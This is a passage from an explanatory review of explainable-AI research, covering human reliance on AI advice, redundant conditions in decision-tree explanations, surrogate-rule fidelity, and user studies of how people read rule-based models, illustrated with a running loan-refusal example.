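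In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Schemmer and colleagues did better by highlighting the words behind an AI's verdict on whether a hotel review was fake. Relative AI reliance rose from about 30% to 39%, with no significant change in relative self-reliance.

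Splitting results by whether the advice was right is useful for other measures too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four versions of an AI adviser, which gave either one combined answer or advice broken down by type of data, with or without a plain-language explanation. Explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice about equally often without explanations (40.0%) and with them (37.7%). According to the paper, the gain should not be read as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

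Measuring any of this requires enough cases of wrong advice. The model in the hotel study was right 86% of the time, so it would have made only two or three errors on 16 randomly chosen reviews. Schemmer and colleagues instead picked reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. That gave them more errors to study, but participants received much worse advice than the model normally gives. They got no feedback during the main task, so they had little chance to notice. Officers who used a system every day that was wrong half the time would probably learn to ignore it.

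### When ratings and simplified tasks mislead

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether measures that are easy to collect predict those that take more effort. Participants saw 24 pictures of meals, along with explanations from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some explanations showed four other meals that the AI treated as similar, and others listed the main ingredients it had recognised. The ingredient lists are closer to a trace because they give facts from which a reader can reason to the conclusion, though they don't state a rule.

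In one experiment, 183 people did a simulation task. They saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The results for the two kinds of explanation were:

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
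| Predicting the AI: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed when they had to make the decisions themselves. They also trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, although they were much worse at catching its errors with those lists. A designer who relied on their ratings would have chosen the version with which people missed more errors. The simulation scores were the same for both versions, so the designer could not have found the problem from those either.

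Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the tasks require different amounts of effort. People have to study an explanation to predict what the AI will do, but when judging a meal they can glance at the explanation and accept the recommendation. A small follow-up is consistent with this account. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which forced them to pay attention. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the simulation task.

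The evidence has limits. The two kinds of explanation led to similar accuracy overall, and the advantage of similar meals appeared only when the AI was wrong. The AI was simulated, and little depended on the answers. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so those results are unlikely to be due to chance. They also cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias. Ratings can mislead, though these experiments can't show how often.

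A simulation task is still worth running on a rule learner. If officers can't work out the result of applying two rules to Ben, the lender has found a problem with little effort. If they can, the lender still needs to test the officers on real applications, including some that the rules get wrong.

### How rarely researchers test with people

Most papers on explainable AI seem to report no test with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainability. Of these, 253 mentioned some kind of evaluation with people in their titles or abstracts. The team read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had actually done one.

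The true share is almost certainly higher. Suh and colleagues didn't read the other 18,001 papers, so they missed any experiment that the title and abstract didn't describe in their search terms. They searched for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a very common name for this kind of research. They point out that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested anything with people. They also cite Nauta and colleagues, who surveyed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five evaluated their methods with users. That is probably a better guide to work at those conferences.

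Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and several had only two or three domain experts. Many used college students to test systems meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists. Some simply asked participants whether they found the system explainable, or had them compare its explanation with one that contained obvious mistakes.

Suh and colleagues found that some of the papers that mentioned people but tested none justified this by claiming that their method was explainable by design and so needed no experiment. Advocates of rule learners can easily make the same mistake.

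## What logic guarantees about a rule-based explanation

Some claims about rule learners are matters of logic and need no experiment. When a system prints a trace, anyone can check that the decision follows from the rules and the facts on record, which is not possible with an opaque model. But this guarantees less than "self-explanatory" suggests, because a valid trace can include conditions that made no difference and omit other routes to the same decision. If the rules imitate another model, the guarantee covers only the rules, not the model they imitate.

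### What a trace proves

Ana's first trace proves that the system refuses anyone with a low income and high debts, whatever else is on their record or is added later. The payment rule gives a weaker guarantee because it contains a "not". It yields a refusal only while the record has no guarantor, so a new fact can remove the conclusion. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic.

Neither trace proves that the rules are right. Shakerin and Gupta (2020), in *White-box Induction From SVM Models*, learned six rules for diagnosing heart disease from patients' records. According to one of them, a patient has heart disease if a thallium test (a heart scan) shows a reversible defect, the chest pain is of the type doctors call asymptomatic, and exercise brings on angina. About 10% of the patients that the six rules diagnosed with heart disease didn't have it, even though each diagnosis would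 follow correctly from the rules.

A single trace also doesn't show whether other derivations exist. A man of 50 who meets all three conditions of that rule and also has a blocked major vessel satisfies at least four of the six rules. A doctor who sees only the first trace and doubts the angina result might think the diagnosis no longer holds, but the other three rules don't mention angina. In a small rule set, a developer can fix this fairly easily by printing every rule that applies.

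### Conditions that make no difference

Suppose a model's output is positive whenever x1 or x2 is true. A decision tree for this model has to test one of them first:

```
Is x1 true?
    yes: positive
    no:  Is x2 true?
             yes: positive
             no:  negative
```

If x1 is false and x2 is true, the path through the tree has two conditions, "x1 is false" and "x2 is true". The second is enough, because the output would still be positive if x1 were true. The path is a correct proof, but it wrongly suggests that x1 being false helped produce the result.

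Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that the number of unnecessary conditions on a decision tree path can grow without limit. One example is a model that is positive if at least one of m inputs is true. Whichever input the tree tests first, a "yes" settles the output and a "no" leaves the same task with one input fewer. Every correct tree therefore has a path with m conditions, of which only the last is needed. With 20 inputs, 19 of the conditions on that path are unnecessary, whatever algorithm learned the tree.

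Something similar could happen to Ana. Suppose the lender redraws its two rules as a tree that asks about missed payments first, then guarantors, then income and debts. Once a clerk enters her brother's guarantee, Ana's path to refusal lists a missed payment, a guarantor, low income and high debts. She could reasonably conclude that the guarantor counted against her. The trace from the original rules would list only her income and debts.

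Rule sets can also have unnecessary conditions. If one rule refuses people with a missed payment and a low income, and another refuses people with a missed payment and an income that isn't low, a missed payment alone is enough for refusal.

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case that fixes the model's output whatever the other facts are, and that no longer does so if any fact is removed. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of everything else about it.

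In symbols, let κ be the model, v the case and S a set of the case's features:

```
S is sufficient:  for every possible case x,
                  if x agrees with v on all features in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

S is minimal:     no proper subset of S is sufficient
```

A sufficient reason must meet both conditions. (Barceló and colleagues use the term for any set that meets the first, and then look for the smallest.) Ana has two sufficient reasons. One is her low income and high debts, and the other is her missed payment and the lack of a guarantor on record. Each matches one of the lender's rules, so neither trace contains anything unnecessary.

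"Every possible case" includes combinations that never occur in practice, such as a teenager with thirty years in the same job. A fact can count as necessary merely because it excludes such a combination. One of Izza and colleagues' methods lets users add constraints that rule these combinations out.

To find a sufficient reason in a tree, a program can start with all the conditions on a path and drop them one at a time. After each drop, it checks whether the remaining conditions allow a path to a different output. If they do, it puts the condition back. In the example above, it first drops "x1 is false". The only negative path requires x2 to be false, which the remaining condition rules out, so "x1 is false" stays out. When the program then drops "x2 is true", the negative path becomes possible, so it restores that condition. Each check takes only one pass through the tree.

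The result depends on the order in which the program tries the conditions. Izza and colleagues found a path of ten conditions that contained 39 sufficient reasons, each with two to four conditions. A sufficient reason can also involve facts that the path never tests. If x1 and x2 are both true, the tree above stops after x1, though x2 alone would have been enough. Anyone who prints just one sufficient reason is therefore making a choice, and a lender could choose the least embarrassing one.

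### How common the problem is

Izza and colleagues measured redundancy in trees that two programs learned from 67 public datasets. Interpretable AI is designed to produce interpretable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of six. They ran the other program, ITI, with pruning to keep its trees small. On average, 32.1% of the paths in Interpretable AI's trees and 46.9% in ITI's had at least one unnecessary condition.

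For a lending dataset, Interpretable AI produced a tree with 23 paths, 73% of which included unnecessary features. These redundant paths covered 80% of all possible input combinations, and on average a quarter of the features on each were unnecessary. A lender that read reasons directly off this tree would often give applicants at least one irrelevant reason.

Even trees made as small as possible can have redundant paths, which contain conditions the prediction doesn't need. In four published trees from algorithms that search for the best sparse tree, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One of these trees classifies final positions in noughts and crosses. It has a path with five conditions, but two of them, a cross in the top right corner and a cross in the bottom right, are enough for the prediction. Izza and colleagues also checked 24 example trees from textbooks and papers,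 and every one had at least one redundant path.

Limiting a tree's depth can still reduce redundancy. *On Explaining Decision Trees*, a 2020 forerunner of this work, reports results for a mortality dataset. Interpretable AI's tree had a depth of six and 56 paths, 8% of them redundant, and was 74% accurate. ITI's tree had a depth of 26 and 433 paths, 61% of them redundant, and was 76% accurate. The programs differ in other ways, so depth may not account for the whole difference. A limit is also no guarantee against redundancy, since the lending tree was no deeper than six.

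Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. The conclusion depends on that definition, because a path with six conditions, one of them unnecessary, is still a correct proof that most people could follow. Removing the redundancy is also fast, taking an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI, compared with 70 seconds to train one.

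The more reasonable conclusion is that developers should print sufficient reasons instead of raw paths. This weakens the claim that trees explain themselves, because a second program has to produce the explanation. But unlike a surrogate, which approximates the model it explains, this program gives reasons that are provably true of the tree.

### What "else" leaves out

In a rule list, each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed:

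```
if A then ...
else if B then ...
else if C then ...

The third rule really applies when:  not A, and not B, and C
```

The reader needs to know about the "nots" only if an earlier rule would have predicted something different. In the re-offending list that Rudin gives, the third rule predicts an arrest for people with more than three prior offences, and the two rules before it also predict arrests. Anyone with more than three priors gets the same prediction whichever of these rules applies, so "more than three priors" is a sufficient reason by itself. In the medical list described earlier, the first two rules give different ratings, so the "not" is part of the reason.

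Predictions at the end of a list are the hardest to explain. Suppose Rudin's list predicts no arrest for a woman of 30 with one prior offence because none of its three rules applies to her. Her single prior blocks the second and third rules. The first applies only to men aged 18 to 20, so either her sex or her age blocks it. She therefore has two sufficient reasons: one prior and being a woman, or one prior and being 30. If a trace recorded only that three rules failed, she would have to work out these reasons herself. In a list of fifty rules, an explanation of the final "else" has to account for all fifty failures.

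Rule sets have the same difficulty with negative outputs. The lender's system has a derivation for every refusal but none for an acceptance, because it accepts an applicant when it can't derive a refusal. To explain an acceptance, a program has to find facts that block every rule.

### How hard these questions are for a computer

Barceló and colleagues suggest a way to compare models without asking people anything. They call one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer needs less work to answer questions about its decisions. Their results cover decision trees, perceptrons (simple linear models that add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold) and neural networks with several layers:

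| Question about a decision | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts guarantee the output? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Do some k facts or fewer guarantee it? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Could changing k facts or fewer reverse it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| How many cases that share these facts get a positive output? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

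"Polynomial" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which usually makes the problem practical to solve. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for problems with the other labels, and most researchers believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder than NP-complete ones.

Trees do better than neural networks on all four questions, which supports the common view that they are easier to explain, but they don't do better than linear models on every question. To find the smallest set of facts that guarantees a perceptron's output, a program can rank the facts by how strongly each one pushes towards that output, then find the smallest k for which the top k facts are enough. This doesn't work in a tree, where the effect of one fact depends on the others. A program can quickly find a set of facts in a tree from which nothing can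 be removed without losing the guarantee, but it may not be able to find the smallest such set quickly.

These results describe the worst case as models grow, and finding the shortest reason in a tree with 23 paths is still easy in practice. A computer could also quickly find a sufficient reason that nobody understands. Barceló and colleagues stress that they don't offer their measure as the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions refer to people.

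The table doesn't cover rule sets, and the results for trees don't carry over to them. To check that some facts guarantee a refusal, a program has to show that at least one rule applies whatever the remaining facts are, and different rules may cover different possibilities. In general this check is coNP-complete, as it is for neural networks. The conditions of any rule that applies are already known to guarantee the output, so the hard part is finding out whether fewer conditions would be enough.

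ILP adds another complication because its cases don't come with a fixed list of features. A program could treat every possible fact as a feature, but a family database with 100 people would then need 10,000 features just to record who is whose parent.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) later extended this kind of analysis to ensembles, which combine many models, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) extended it to additive models.

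### Long explanations and missing names

An explanation can still be long after its unnecessary conditions are removed. The largest tree that Izza and colleagues report on has 9,969 nodes. One of its paths has 48 conditions, of which only nine are needed. Another has 42, and its sufficient reasons contain between 10 and 14. Few people could keep that many conditions in mind, but removing any more would make the explanation false or incomplete.

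Developers can instead look for smaller theories from the start. Shakerin and Gupta's algorithm produced 22 lines for a credit dataset, compared with Aleph's 30, and 5 lines for a breast cancer dataset, compared with Aleph's 20. It was also more accurate on both. Shakerin and Gupta assume that readers will find the shorter programs easier to understand.

One way to shorten a theory is to invent a new predicate. Zhang and colleagues describe an operation that does this when two rules have some conditions in common. Suppose a learner has found these rules:

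```
refuse(X) ← missed_payment(X), low_income(X)
refuse(X) ← missed_payment(X), no_savings(X)
```

It can replace them with:

```
refuse(X) ← missed_payment(X), inv1(X)
inv1(X)   ← low_income(X)
inv1(X)   ← no_savings(X)
```

Both versions refuse the same people. A person might call the new predicate "short of money", but the learner has no access to that name. The operation doesn't shorten the theory when only two rules use the predicate, but it can make the theory much shorter when twenty do. But the trace then contains lines such as "inv1(ana)", which are valid but meaningless to Ana. The system could print the definition as well, though this helps less if the definition contains other invented predicates. Experiments are needed to find out how much missing names hinder readers.

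### Conditions supplied by a neural network

Every trace ends in facts that the system takes as given. Suppose Ana's lender uses a neural network to read scanned payslips, and the network classifies her income as low. The trace would show "low_income(ana)" as a fact, as if a clerk had typed it in. If the network had misread a digit, the derivation would still be valid, and the rules would not explain the mistake.

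Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, built explanations of this mixed kind. They trained three neural networks to tell normal faces from collages in which the eyes, nose and mouth were in the wrong places. They then trained small detectors to find those features from the networks' internal activity, using about 450 labelled images for each feature. A program turned the detected positions into facts, such as one part being above another, and Aleph learned rules from them. For a network called VGG16 it found:

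```
face(F) ← contains(F, A), isa(A, nose),
          contains(F, B), isa(B, mouth), top_of(A, B),
          contains(F, C), top_of(C, A)
```

A picture is therefore a face if it has a nose above a mouth and something else above the nose. The rule doesn't specify what that something else is. Only a reader who knows that the detectors detect only eyes, noses and mouths can work out that it must be an eye.

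The relations in this rule are easy to check, but "isa(A, nose)" is true whenever a detector finds a nose, and the rule doesn't show why it did. The detectors were also imprecise. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between the detected and real areas, Rabold and colleagues report scores such as 0.228 for one network's nose detector and 0.350 for VGG16's eye detector. This may have done little harm, because the program used only the middle of each area. But a reader who saw only the rule wouldn't know that its conditions were uncertain. A developer could show the detected areas next to the trace, so that people can at least check whether the detector found a real nose.

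### Equally accurate theories with different reasons

Two theories can fit the same data equally well and still give different reasons for the same decision. In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Interpretable AI and ITI both produced trees that were 100% accurate on a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, but one tree has 20 paths and the other has 12. The two trees may classify the same mushroom as poisonous for different reasons, and accuracy gives no grounds for preferring either.

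Veronese and colleagues measured this kind of difference in two simulated robots that learn to fetch shelves in a warehouse. They used ILP to derive rules from each robot's behaviour, then compared the two sets of rules by how many rule bodies they shared and by how often they led to the same actions in the same situation. As training went on, the two sets came to agree more on most actions, but their rule bodies remained about as different as before. Part of that remaining difference is an artefact of the first measure, which treats two rules as completely different even if one requires a shelf within two cells and the other within three.

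ILP is especially prone to this problem if its search has few restrictions. Zhang and colleagues warn that ILP systems often search a vast space of possible solutions and that the theories they find are very sensitive to noise.

Ana's original traces would still be true if a rival theory were equally accurate, because they describe the model that made the decision. But they would be poor evidence about what causes people to default on loans. Neural networks have the same problem, so this isn't a reason to prefer them. A lender that wants to learn about its customers could train many theories and look for conditions that appear in nearly all the accurate ones.

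### Rules that imitate another model

When rules are a surrogate for another model, a trace proves only what the rules imply. How much it reveals about the original model depends on fidelity, meaning how often the rules and the model give the same output.

The face rules agreed with the three networks on 99.05%, 99.60% and 99.75% of 1,998 test images, but the task made such high fidelity almost inevitable. Each network classified more than 99% of the images correctly, so any rule that was also at least 99% correct had to agree with it on at least 98% of them, regardless of how the network worked internally.

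AlexNet's rule also differs from those for the other two networks. It requires a third part that is above both the nose and the mouth and to the left of the nose, but it doesn't directly require the nose to be above the mouth. AlexNet may work differently, or Aleph may have found another rule that fits, and the fidelity score can't show which. Rabold and colleagues point out that the features they chose may not match the ones the networks rely on. A more informative test would use images on which the competing rules disagree.

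Some researchers use "fidelity" to mean something else. Shakerin and Gupta learned their heart disease rules to explain a support vector machine (SVM), a model that separates two classes with a boundary that can be very complicated. They define fidelity as how well the rules model the SVM, but they measure it by comparing the rules with the correct diagnoses. The rules were right for 90% of patients and the SVM for 80%, so the two must disagree on at least 10% of patients. The rules predict better than the SVM, but these disagreements make them a worse explanation of it. A hospital would do better to use the rules instead of the SVM, and then their fidelity to the SVM wouldn't matter.

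Veronese and colleagues are more careful, and their results are weaker. Their activation rate is the share of warehouse robots' actions that the rules also derive from what the robots could see. It rose from around 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so the final rules still missed more than 70% of the actions. Even this rate overstates how well the rules match the robots' behaviour, because it doesn't penalise rules for also recommending actions that the robots didn't take.

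The average combines very different results for different actions. The rules for loading a shelf matched the robots' behaviour much better than the rules for moving and turning. The loading rules also held up fairly well when Veronese and colleagues tried them in larger warehouses, where the activation rate generally fell. An engineer could use the loading rules with some confidence but should be wary of the rest.

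A rule that rarely matches the model can read just as well as one that nearly always does. Under one extracted rule, for example, a robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. This sounds sensible because a person would do the same, but that is no evidence that the robot moves for that reason. Anyone who publishes extracted rules should therefore print a fidelity score next to each one, showing how often it matches the model.

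## Experiments on how well people read rule models

A computer can check that a trace is valid, but only experiments can show how long people take to read a rule model and how often they misread it. People who know some logic mostly read short rules accurately, though the layout of the rules and the number of new concepts a reader has to take in both matter a great deal. Whether people find a rule convincing is a separate question, and they sometimes prefer a long rule to an equally accurate short one.

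### Tables, trees and rules

The lender could also lay out its two rules as a decision table, a grid in which every applicant fits exactly one row:

| Missed payment? | Guarantor on record? | Low income and high debts? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Either | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | No | Accept |
| No | Either | Yes | Refuse |
| No | Either | No | Accept |

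A reader can use the table to look up who gets accepted, but has to work it out from the rules because they list only the ways to be refused.

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared decision tables, trees and rules for credit scoring. People answered most accurately with tables and preferred them. With larger models, people made more mistakes, took longer and felt less confident. Huysmans and colleagues concluded that a model above a certain size is of limited practical use. But Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, note that the effect of size was weaker in parts of the study. They add that the participants may have known little about the subject, which could have made large models harder to understand.

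Tables aren't always the best format. Subramanian and colleagues found in 1992 that people preferred trees to tables for games. Tables can also grow quickly, since ten yes-or-no conditions can require up to 1,024 rows.

A later experiment found that size matters for trees too. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) measured how long people took to classify cases and explain classifications with different trees, and found that more complex trees were clearly harder to use. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), machine learning graduate students used decision trees to answer counterfactual questions and find high-risk groups. They did at least as well with the trees as with the alternatives, but their results are a poor guide to how well loan officers would do.

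### Rule sets and rule lists

In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) compared an unordered rule set with an ordered list. They recruited 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford, all familiar with "and", "or" and if-then-else. Each student saw one of the two models, both learned from the same medical records covering six diseases.

Students answered ten questions about whether some facts about a patient were enough to be sure of a diagnosis. For example, one rule in a set predicts lung cancer for smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness. If a student knows only that a patient smokes and has a respiratory illness, the right answer is no, because the patient may be under 50. In two more questions, students had to describe everyone the model would diagnose with a particular disease.

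| | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions: correct | 97% | 82% |
| True-or-false questions: average time | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Descriptions: correct | 81% | 17% |
| Descriptions: average time | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Descriptions: average length | 31 words | 121 words |

The most common mistake with the list was forgetting that a rule applies only if no earlier rule does. Students with the set made mistakes too, such as leaving out a condition or describing only one of several rules for a disease.

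The large gap in descriptions probably reflects a real difficulty with "else", but the experiment exaggerates how well people understand sets. When two rules in a set predict different diseases, the model has to break the tie, and when no rule applies, it has to use a default. Tie-breaks and defaults together decided 14% to 22% of cases across Lakkaraju and colleagues' datasets. A full description of who gets a diagnosis would have to cover these cases, but the grading guidelines don't mention them. Ana's lender avoids ties because both of its rules lead to refusal.

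The two models also differed in more than format, since they came from different algorithms and contained different rules. The description times and lengths cover only correct descriptions. If the two groups were about the same size, only about eight descriptions of the list were correct, so the average of 397 seconds is rough.

Students with the list did fairly well on questions about particular patients, but few could describe the model as a whole. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found a similar gap when people predicted an AI's decisions and also wrote down the rule they thought it followed. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of decisions correctly, 12 stated the rule correctly, nine stated a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. The numbers are small and the analysis was exploratory, but the results suggest that people can do well on simulation tasks without knowing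 the rule. For example, a loan officer could predict most refusals and still give Ana the wrong reason for hers.

### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on the content of rules in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019). They wrote rule sets by hand about what imaginary aliens like to eat, or which medicines would treat them. Under one rule, an alien that is calm, or that is nodding while it is sunny, wants either spices or a meal of vegetables and grains. Participants had to read the rules because they couldn't use what they already knew about food or medicine.

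Each participant answered three kinds of question. They chose a meal or medicine that the rules would recommend (simulation), checked a recommendation against the rules (verification), or worked out whether a recommendation's correctness would change if one fact changed (counterfactual). One pair of experiments varied the number of lines from two to ten and the number of terms in each rule's output from two to five. A second pair varied the number of new concepts (one, three or five) and whether each was named and defined separately or written out in full wherever it occurred. The third pair varied how often the relevant conditions appeared in the rules, from two to five times.

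The table gives the estimated change in the time people took to reach a correct answer:

| Change | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |
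| Counterfactual question instead of simulation (in the experiments on size) | +21.0 seconds | +13.7 seconds |

Going from one new concept to five therefore added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only eight or nine. The effects of new concepts were statistically significant in both versions, but the effects of repetition were not significant in either. According to the paper's text, the effects of lines and output terms were significant only for food, but according to the p-values in its table, they were significant only for medicine. This discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion because the estimates for the two versions are similar.

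None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. People under time pressure might well make more mistakes instead of taking longer. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on size, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a quarter of the odds for a simulation question in the medical version, and less than a fifth in the food version. This matters for Ana, who needs to know what would have changed her result.

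People were slower with named concepts, though Lage and colleagues had expected the names to save time. This matters for ILP systems that invent predicates, since defining "inv1" may make a theory shorter and still slow its readers down. But the names saved little reading in this test, because each named concept appeared only twice after its definition and readers had to use every concept to reach an answer. A familiar name such as "grandparent", used in twenty rules, could speed readers up. Lage and colleagues suggest testing both familiarity and frequency of use.

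Lakkaraju and colleagues' algorithm penalises overlap between rules, partly to make them easier to read. But repetition had only a small effect, so Lage and colleagues suggest that developers concentrate on length and new concepts instead. Overlap still matters when the overlapping rules disagree, because a reader then has to know how the model breaks ties.

These results come from an unusually capable group. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but analysed only 367. They excluded nearly all the others for failing to get a full set of three practice questions right in two attempts. In a longer report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), they suggest that many of those excluded were rushing to get paid, but in the conference paper they also acknowledge that the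 tasks were hard for lay people. Someone like Ana may find rules much harder to read than these 367 people did.

The design also can't show whether readable rules improve decisions. An answer counts as correct in these experiments if it follows from the rules, so a person could score 100% even if following those rules would harm every alien.

More recent work suggests that comprehension tests can be too easy to separate good formats from bad ones. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) presented models for loans and online fraud as an equation and as three simpler rules. People correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of cases, whichever form they saw. They found all three rules easier than the equation but disagreed about which form they would use in practice. People in finance and risk chose a "directional" rule in 57% of assessments and point-based rules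 in 29%, while AI researchers chose the directional rule in 18% and point-based rules in 72%. Developers who pick the format they like best may therefore pick one that loan officers don't want.

### Understanding a rule and believing it

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. Their examples are rules for predicting whether a city has a high quality of living. Anyone can apply the rule "at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000", but people rated it poorly, while they rated "many events take place" highly.

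Developers often assume that shorter rules are better on both counts. To test this for plausibility, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed online workers from the US, Britain and Canada pairs of rules and asked which was more plausible. The rules in a pair applied to similar numbers of cases but usually differed in length. These two rules from the mushroom data, for instance, are about equally general:

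```
poisonous ← foul odour

poisonous ← white veil, close gill spacing, no bruises,
            one ring, silky stalk surface above the ring
```

The first applies to 2,160 mushrooms in the data and the second to 2,192, and every one of them is poisonous.

The first experiment collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs of rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues measured the link between rule length and preference with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 (people always prefer the shorter rule) through 0 (no link) to 1 (people always prefer the longer one). τ was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for quality of living in cities, so people tended to prefer longer rules on those topics. It was close to zero for traffic accidents and films. People did not significantly prefer shorter rules on any of the four topics.

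One possible reason is that people misread "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means that he invited both groups, not just the colleagues who are also his friends. A reader who takes "and" this way will think each extra condition makes a rule cover more cases, when it makes the rule cover fewer. Such a reader would think the lender's income rule refuses everyone with a low income and everyone with high debts.

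Fürnkranz and colleagues checked this by adding questions to the entry quiz in which one rule had conditions that couldn't all be true at once. The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) and fell to τ = 0.28 for mushrooms. The quiz may also have removed careless people, so misreading "and" may not explain the whole change. But the failure rates alone are a good reason for a lender to write "both a low income and high debts" in its letters.

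For mushrooms, another explanation is that the longer rule gives a fuller description. Fürnkranz and colleagues compare it to describing an elephant. "It has a trunk" is enough to identify one, but you learn much more about elephants from a list that includes their size, grey skin, tusks and big ears. What readers already know may matter too. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare models. The students found larger models more comprehensible for labour agreements, which they probably knew something about, but preferred smaller ones for contact lenses.

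This creates a problem for the previous section's advice to print only sufficient reasons. Removing unnecessary conditions makes an explanation more precise, but some readers may find the shorter explanation less convincing. A lender should still remove them, because a condition that played no part in the refusal could lead Ana to try to change the wrong thing.

### Nine out of ten, or eighty out of a hundred

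Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, list twenty psychological effects that could distort how people read learned rules. One is insensitivity to sample size, the tendency to give too little weight to the amount of data behind a percentage. Their example uses two rules about films:

```
good rating ← released in 2006, in English              80% correct
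good rating ← released in 2006, directed by John Smith  90% correct
```

The percentage is the rule's confidence, the share of matching cases that it gets right. Rule learners usually also report support, which measures how many cases back the rule up. Suppose the first rule matches 100 films and gets 80 right, while the second matches ten and gets nine right. Many people would choose the second rule because 90% is more than 80%.

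But ten films are very little evidence. A rule that is right only 70% of the time would still get at least nine out of ten films right about 15% of the time. A standard 95% confidence interval for the John Smith rule runs from about 60% to 98%, compared with 71% to 87% for the first rule. The true accuracy of the John Smith rule could easily be lower. Rule learners make this problem worse because they search through huge numbers of candidate rules, and some will do well on a few cases by luck.

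Kliegr and colleagues recommend showing counts instead of percentages, since psychologists have found that people make fewer errors of judgment with counts. They also suggest showing confidence intervals. But Fürnkranz and colleagues' third experiment suggests that counts may not be enough. Participants saw both counts and percentages for pairs of film rules. In one pair, for example, one rule was right about 518 of 995 films (52%) and the other about 29 of 55 (53%). People tended to prefer rules with higher confidence (τ = 0.24), while support had no significant effect (τ = −0.08). The experiment covered only 32 pairs of rules and 40 participants, and people might have paid more attention to the counts without percentages next to them. A lender could stop its system from using rules based on very little data, so that nobody has to correct for people's neglect of sample size.

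Other biases on the list could affect Ana's lender. An officer might confuse "most people who default had missed a payment" with "most people who miss a payment default", although the second can be false when the first is true. People may also treat all the conditions in a rule as equally important, or give too much weight to the one they read first.

Kliegr and colleagues say that most of this still needs testing on rules, and that some of it may not transfer well. In the best-known example of the conjunction fallacy, people read a description of Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and 85% judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They were wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But an extra condition can make an if-then rule's prediction more accurate by excluding cases that the shorter rule gets wrong, so people who prefer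 a longer rule aren't necessarily making a mistake.

### Rules that a language model puts into words

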